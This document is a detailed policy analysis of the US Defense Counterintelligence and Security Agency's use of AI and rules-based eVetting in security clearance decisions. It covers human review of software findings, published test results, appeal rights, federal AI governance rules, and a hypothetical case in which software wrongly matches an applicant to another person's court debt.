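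In the emissions experiment, offering a bonus to the most accurate 10 percent made no meaningful difference, although the bonus was less than one British pound. People with a less favorable view of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, even though they also rejected more correct figures. Beck and colleagues also had half the participants type in the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's. Those participants let more errors through, perhaps to avoid the extra work, but they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy didn't suffer. If DCSA made analysts write a long justification for every disagreement with the software, they might disagree less often just to avoid the writing.

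DCSA could also plant known errors in some packages, as researchers do in these experiments. It might replace one Lindqvist with the other, or delete the clause that gives the fund access to technical data, and count how many analysts noticed. Removing evidence would test for errors of omission. A supervisor would have to correct each altered package before anyone acted on it, and analysts would need to know that the agency ran such tests. The tests would show DCSA how often analysts catch planted errors, though these studies don't show that planting errors makes people more careful.

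### Whether approving a conclusion is a decision

On one reading of Nehmer's remark, the analyst only signs a conclusion that the software has prepared. Even then, the analyst makes a decision if different evidence would have led to a different result. A judge who signs an order drafted by a clerk has still decided the case if she read the papers and would have refused to sign a bad draft. To decide in the same way, the analyst needs access to the sources, the authority to disagree and enough time to use both.

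If we guess that checking one item against its source takes 10 minutes, checking all 40 would take 6 hours and 40 minutes, which still fits Nehmer's promise of "hours." Doing this for 4,300 companies would take the equivalent of about 14 full-time analysts. All 43,000 would take about 143, well above the 80 that DCSA forecast for its counterintelligence office. So DCSA could fully check the more serious cases, but most of the others would probably get a quick look. Even a full check would miss evidence that the software had failed to collect.

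If DCSA analysts approved 99 percent of packages unchanged, that could mean the software was nearly always right or that nobody was checking. Planting errors in some packages could show whether anyone was, because analysts who were really checking would reject most of the altered packages.

### eVetting and approval without a reviewer

DCSA already skips this review for some people through eVetting, which applies written rules to simple cases. The Pentagon began using eVetting, then called electronic adjudication, in 2010 for investigations that included Secret clearances.

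*Tier 1 and Tier 3 eAdjudication Business Rule Validation* (Youpa, Baweja and colleagues, 2018) describes how eAdjudication works. Tier 3 was the investigation for Secret clearances, and Tier 1 covered low-risk jobs and access to government buildings. The investigating agency first had to label a case "No Issues." The software then compared the applicant's questionnaire with a list of acceptable answers, such as "no" to a question about recent police records. It did the same with the results of each record check, and it searched internal security files for incidents reported since the investigation began. If everything matched, the software approved the applicant without an adjudicator signing off. It could not refuse anyone, and it sent any case with a mismatch to a person.

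Ruth Alder, the hypothetical engineer, would not have qualified for e-adjudication, because she needs a Top Secret clearance. DCSA's *e-Adjudication*, an undated web page, lists the service only for Tier 1, Tier 3 and Tier 3 reinvestigations. A colleague with a clean record who needed a Secret clearance could have been approved without an adjudicator reading the file.

The range of eligible cases has since grown. *FY26 Q2 Personnel Vetting QPR* (2026), a government progress report, describes the service as covering cases with "no or low-risk issues" and announces a new version for moderate-risk public trust jobs. That description doesn't make clear what counts as a low-risk issue, and the government restricted distribution of the detailed rules in the past. Publishing the rules could show applicants which answers avoid a human review, but keeping them secret makes it hard for outsiders to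 judge the threshold.

The Pentagon has tested this system much more openly than its AI. In the 2018 study, researchers compared the software's results with human decisions in 2,444 first-time Tier 3 cases. The software approved 55 percent and sent the rest to a person. Human adjudicators had approved all 2,444, so the study could not test whether the software would approve someone a human had refused.

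The Tier 1 test was more informative. Human reviewers decided 100 of the 1,547 cases unfavorably, and the software sent all 100 to a person. That is reassuring, but even if the 100 were a random sample, the true miss rate could be as high as 3 percent.

That comparison also exposed human mistakes. Adjudicators had sent some cases back to the requesting agencies, although the software had approved them. Officials reviewed these cases and found that the adjudicators had mistaken them for childcare cases, which follow a different procedure, and should have approved all of them. Consistency is an advantage of written rules, and human decisions aren't always a reliable standard for judging software.

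Two years later, *eAdjudication* (Baweja, Morse and colleagues, 2020) tested a broader sample of 6,331 Tier 3 cases, only a third of which had the "No Issues" label. The software approved 3.5 percent and sent the rest to human adjudicators, who approved all but one. After the researchers loosened several rules, the software approved 12.4 percent, with no known misses. But the sample had only one unfavorable case, so the test could show almost nothing about whether looser rules would let the wrong people through.

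Many of the false alarms came from trivial details. The software sent a case to a human reviewer if the applicant misremembered the month they graduated or was a boy too young to register for the draft. It also stopped 1,114 cases, nearly 18 percent of the sample, because the applicant had a relative who was not a US citizen, most often a Mexican. None of these applicants was refused for that reason alone, but a rule like this makes people from immigrant families more likely to wait for a manual review.

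eVetting and Nehmer's proposal would use people differently. eVetting sends doubtful cases to a person and approves the rest, so an adjudicator normally never sees a case that the software has wrongly approved. Its safety depends on very strict rules and on later audits. Under an earlier version, officials periodically rechecked a random 1 percent of approvals, and Youpa and colleagues recommended continuing regular audits. Nehmer would have an analyst see every package, which should allow the software to do harder work, but only if the analyst really checks it.

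Under eVetting, an applicant can become eligible for access to secrets without any official considering them individually. This could be reconciled with DCSA's promise that people will own every trust decision if approving a clean case involves no real judgment. Baweja and colleagues wrote that the system does not perform "any investigation, mitigation, or adjudication," since it only recognizes cases with nothing to weigh. The Performance Accountability Council, however, describes it as automating adjudication.

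The government has made this kind of promise before. Defense One (2019) quoted an official named Carpenter as saying of a planned vetting system that "no decision will be made by a machine." Carpenter may have been thinking of difficult cases or refusals, but the statement was too broad, because the Pentagon had by then been issuing automated approvals for about nine years.

In March 2026, OPM's suitability director told agencies to use eVetting wherever a case meets its criteria (Knouff 2026, *Streamlining Vetting Processes in Support of the Merit Hiring Plan*, a memo to personnel chiefs). An agency that declines must base its decision on "demonstrable data." Knouff also expected DCSA to begin offering automated preliminary determinations in fiscal 2026, which would let software decide that some people can start work early. The Performance Accountability Council had scheduled that step for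 August.

Asking for data is reasonable, since an agency might otherwise reject a good system out of habit. But the council's spring report gives no error rate for eVetting, and the published tests include too few refused applicants to show how often it approves someone it shouldn't. In 2018, Youpa and colleagues recommended testing the rules on past cases that had ended in refusal. The most useful cases would be those an adjudicator refused even though investigators had labeled them "No Issues", because the label alone would not have stopped the software from approving them.

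## What rules apply and how a wrong decision can be challenged

eVetting can approve people but not refuse them. If Ruth Alder, the hypothetical engineer, doesn't get her Top Secret clearance, a human adjudicator will have made that decision, and she can contest it under rules much older than the software. Tern Systems, the invented drone software firm, has far fewer ways to fight a finding against it.

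### The standard for people

The adjudicator applies Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued as *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017). It is still the standard in 2026, and RAND urges applicants to read it in full.

SEAD 4 requires a "whole-person" judgment, in which the adjudicator uses the 13 guidelines to weigh all the reliable information available about someone, good and bad. Each guideline lists conditions that raise a concern and others that ease it. The adjudicator also considers how serious the conduct was, how long ago it happened, how old the person was and whether it is likely to happen again.

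Suppose Ruth has a brother in Lisbon. Her contact with him is a concern only if it creates a heightened risk that someone will pressure or exploit her, and the adjudicator can set the concern aside if her ties to the United States are deep enough. Software can find the brother and his address, but no record shows whether Ruth would put him ahead of her country.

The adjudicator doesn't need proof to refuse Ruth. Granting eligibility must be "clearly consistent" with the country's interests, and any doubt counts against the applicant. Software errors are therefore more dangerous here than in a criminal trial, where doubt helps the accused. If the adjudicator can't tell whether a damaging court record belongs to Ruth, she may be refused eligibility.

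SEAD 4 also bars an agency from acting against someone solely because an examiner read a polygraph chart as a sign of deception. The agency must have other significant information. The directive has no similar limit on relying on AI output.

### What a refused applicant can do

*Executive Order 12968*, signed by President Clinton in 1995, sets the minimum protections for applicants who are refused a clearance. A refused applicant gets a written explanation, as detailed as national security allows, and can request the documents behind the decision and the rest of the investigative file. The applicant can hire a lawyer, reply in writing, ask for a review and appear in person at some point. The final appeal goes to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field. But the head of the agency can withhold any of these protections by certifying that providing it would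 reveal classified information, and that certification is conclusive.

Contractors' employees have older and stronger rights. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court ruled that neither Congress nor the president had authorized the Pentagon to revoke an engineer's clearance on the word of witnesses he couldn't confront. President Eisenhower responded with Executive Order 10865, which gives these employees a hearing and a chance to cross-examine witnesses, with exceptions for classified information and confidential informants.

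The Pentagon's *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992) sets out the procedures for these cases. Ruth would receive a statement of reasons and have 20 days to answer each allegation. She could then ask for a hearing before an administrative judge at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals. A government lawyer has to present evidence for any fact she disputes, and Ruth has to explain or mitigate whatever she admits or the government proves. Either side can appeal to a three-member board, which reviews the decision for legal and factual errors but accepts no new evidence.

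If Ruth worked for the Navy, she would have the protections of the 1995 order. Pentagon employees have traditionally been able to appear before one of the same judges, but the judge only recommended a decision to an appeals board. In 2021 the Pentagon ordered changes to make the two routes more alike, so the difference may now be smaller.

SEAD 4 relies on the 1995 order for its review procedures, and the hearing office's judges were still citing the 1960 order and the 1992 directive in 2025. In March 2026 the Pentagon published an update to the form people use to request their DCSA vetting records, according to *DoD Refines Form for Peeking at Your Security Clearance Files* (2026).

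But the protections begin only when the government moves to refuse or revoke a clearance. Ruth can't appeal if DCSA declines to give her an interim clearance. If a false alert delays her case until the contractor gives the job to someone else, the case normally ends because she no longer needs access, and she has no decision to appeal.

### What the courts will review

Thomas Egan lost his job at a submarine base after the Navy refused him a clearance, mainly because of his criminal record. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, could not review the merits of that refusal. The board could check whether the job required a clearance, whether the Navy had refused one and followed the required procedures, and whether a transfer to another job was feasible.

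Lower courts have applied the same reasoning to themselves. They sometimes hear a claim that an agency broke its own rules or violated the Constitution, though they disagree about how far the constitutional exception goes. A court would probably not decide whether a debt in Ruth's file was hers, but it might consider a complaint that DCSA never let her reply.

The Supreme Court deferred to the agency partly because predicting whether someone will protect secrets takes trained judgment. Ruth's lawyer could argue that an official who merely signed the software's conclusion hadn't exercised that judgment. This argument would be new, and hard to win without evidence of how the official reviewed the file.

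### What a company can contest

If DCSA finds that Tern's Luxembourg investor has too much influence, Tern mostly has to argue with DCSA itself, because the rules for cleared companies offer no equivalent of Ruth's hearing before a judge. Tern can correct its SF 328, submit documents or propose lighter mitigation measures. Covington notes that companies and DCSA often tailor these measures together. Tern's executives can still use the individual appeal process if DCSA refuses their personal clearances.

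Tern's chances of a successful challenge depend on the kind of mistake. If the software confused Martin Lindqvist with Maria Lindqvist, identity papers could prove the error. A prediction that a foreign government might misuse its stake is much harder to disprove, particularly if it rests on classified counterintelligence reports that Tern can't see.

The 2026 proposed rule on unclassified contracts leaves Tern's options even less clear. Because the rule doesn't define "risk to national security," Tern may not know what it has to disprove. Authority is split between DCSA and the office buying the software, so Tern may also not know whom to persuade. If DCSA notifies Tern of a risk during a contract, Tern has little time to dispute it, because within 10 business days it must start a plan of action and confirm that it will comply.

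A losing bidder can normally file a protest with GAO or the Court of Federal Claims. It is uncertain whether a protest could reopen a finding about foreign ownership, and either body might be reluctant to second-guess a security judgment.

Pentagon offices will have to report each year how many of these contracts they ended or didn't award because of foreign influence. If the Pentagon published those numbers, outsiders could see how often companies lost work because of such findings, but not how many of the findings were wrong.

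### Whether federal AI rules cover DCSA

The main rules on the government's own use of AI are in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Its strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on matters such as civil rights, employment or access to critical government services. The definition covers effects on companies as well as people.

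Before using high-impact AI, an agency must test it in a way that reflects real-world results. It must also write an impact assessment and have it reviewed by someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system. Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it, train its operators and, when appropriate, give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal. Existing appeal procedures can meet that last requirement, so DCSA could rely on the hearings already available to Ruth. Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to comply or stop using the AI.

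eVetting appears to be exempt because OMB's definition of AI leaves out systems that only follow rules written by people. The tool that approves people without a reviewer therefore escapes these requirements, while a tool that hands its findings to an analyst might have to meet them.

OMB also excluded AI that forms part of a national security system. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Defends America’s Warfighters and Intelligence Officers* (2026), a fact sheet, describes these as systems that process classified information or support military and intelligence missions. The legal definition is narrower, because routine administrative software, including software for personnel management, doesn't count merely because it supports such a mission. A tool that searches public company registers could therefore fall under OMB's rules, while one that adds classified intelligence about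 the investors probably would not. Whether the rules cover a tool depends on whether the Pentagon treats the system it runs on as a national security system.

If a tool isn't part of a national security system, DCSA must decide whether the tool's output is a principal basis for the vetting decision. If it is, OMB presumes that AI used in pre-employment screening for federal jobs is high-impact. OMB presumes the same of AI translation that directly informs a decision, which could cover software that translates Tern's Luxembourg records. The AI isn't automatically exempt because a human makes the final decision.

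DCSA could still argue that its analyst's judgment, not the software's output, is the principal basis for the decision. That argument would be reasonable only if the analyst had actually checked the evidence.

FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports OPM's view that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably doesn't need the extra safeguards. Although most vetting happens after a job offer, DCSA could use similar reasoning.

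Pilot programs qualify for a separate exemption if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. They must still follow the safeguards where practicable. The longer and more widely DCSA uses its ten planned pilots, the weaker its claim to this exemption becomes.

The disclosure requirements are weaker than the testing requirements. Most agencies must publish a yearly list of their AI uses, but OMB exempted the Pentagon. The Pentagon would still have to publish summaries of any waivers for high-impact AI, and of any decisions that a use presumed to be high-impact is not. The current memo dropped the previous administration's requirement that agencies notify people whom AI had negatively affected, according to Covington's *OMB Issues First Trump 2.0 Era Requirements* (2025). Ruth could not sue to enforce the testing rules, because OMB stated that the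 memo creates no rights for the public.

### Rules for national security systems

The Biden administration's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) identified prohibited and high-impact uses of AI in national security systems and covered AI that affects federal personnel. President Trump rescinded the memorandum behind the framework, along with the memorandum's associated guidance, on June 5, 2026, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

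Trump ordered officials to issue a new governance policy by September 3 and to keep it consistent with OMB's rules where appropriate. As of early December, no such policy appears to be public. If DCSA's AI counts as part of a national security system, outsiders can't tell which detailed requirements now apply to it.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that Trump's new memorandum removed concrete protections and offered little practical guidance in their place. The White House argued that earlier administrations had slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy." The memorandum still requires agencies to test their AI, obey privacy and civil liberties laws, and hold their leaders accountable for doing so. It gave officials 120 days to submit standard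 testing methods for review, but it doesn't guarantee that the public will see them.

For these systems, OMB had pointed agencies to the Pentagon's Responsible AI strategy and ODNI's AI ethics principles. The Pentagon's principles include making AI "traceable," so that staff can understand and audit how it works. This principle supports keeping a record of which findings came from software, but it doesn't entitle an applicant to see the record. Agencies now have to align such policies with Trump's memorandum.

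### If AI matches Ruth to the wrong record

Suppose AI searches court records for Ruth and finds an unpaid $38,000 judgment against another woman, Ruth M. Alder in Phoenix, who was born in the same year. The court's website doesn't show the other woman's Social Security number. The software treats the two women as the same person.

Ruth had truthfully answered on her questionnaire that she had no unpaid judgments. The software marks her answer as a discrepancy, so the incorrect match makes her look dishonest as well as indebted. The apparent lie may hurt her case more than the debt, because SEAD 4 treats deliberate falsification as a significant concern.

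An investigator would probably catch the mistake by asking Ruth about Phoenix, where she has never lived. If the investigator accepted the match without asking, or didn't believe her, an adjudicator might move to deny her clearance. The government would then have to tell her, in a statement of reasons, that it believed she owed the money and had concealed it. It would not necessarily have to tell her that software had found the record.

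Ruth could then request her file, see the other woman's middle initial and address, and send in her own leases and credit report. At a hearing, the government's lawyer would have to prove that the debt was hers. She would probably win, but by then the contractor might have hired someone else.

A person being vetted might never learn that AI was involved. Using an AI platform doesn't by itself create a federal record under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*. The guidance came out in August, as Graham (2026) reported in *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*. Whether AI material counts as a record depends partly on whether officials rely on it in a decision, circulate it or put it into an agency system.

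A match that entered Ruth's file and influenced the decision would probably count. But the National Archives allows agencies to destroy some "intermediary" records once they have created the next one. DCSA might keep the Phoenix judgment and a sentence describing it, but not the software's list of other possible matches or a record of how it selected this one. Unless DCSA labeled the entry as AI-generated, the mistake in Ruth's file could look just like an investigator's.

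Federal law generally requires agencies to verify a computer match independently before cutting off someone's benefits, but this requirement doesn't apply to background checks for security clearances.

### Secrecy and disclosure

DCSA has good reasons to keep some details secret. A foreign intelligence service that knew how the software traced ownership could design a shell company to avoid detection. If it knew which model DCSA used, it could test false documents on the same model until one passed. OMB lists such deliberate manipulation among the risks of government AI. Investigators also have to protect informants and classified sources, whatever software they use.

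Telling Ruth that software had matched her to a court record would reveal almost none of this. She would already know about the record from the statement of reasons. If she had the name, birth date and address used to make the match, she could show more quickly that it was wrong.

DCSA could object that such a notice would soon mean little, because software may eventually handle part of every file. Lawyers might also spend hearings attacking the software when the real dispute was about a debt. Both problems would be smaller if DCSA identified only the AI findings it relied on to refuse someone, and disclosed how the software worked only to the judge and the agency's auditors.

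Disclosure would also help DCSA find its own mistakes. If Ruth wins her case and nobody records that software caused the error, the same tool could match her to the Phoenix debt again during continuous vetting. It could also keep mixing up other people with common names. DCSA could publish how many AI findings applicants disputed and how many proved wrong, without revealing how any search worked.
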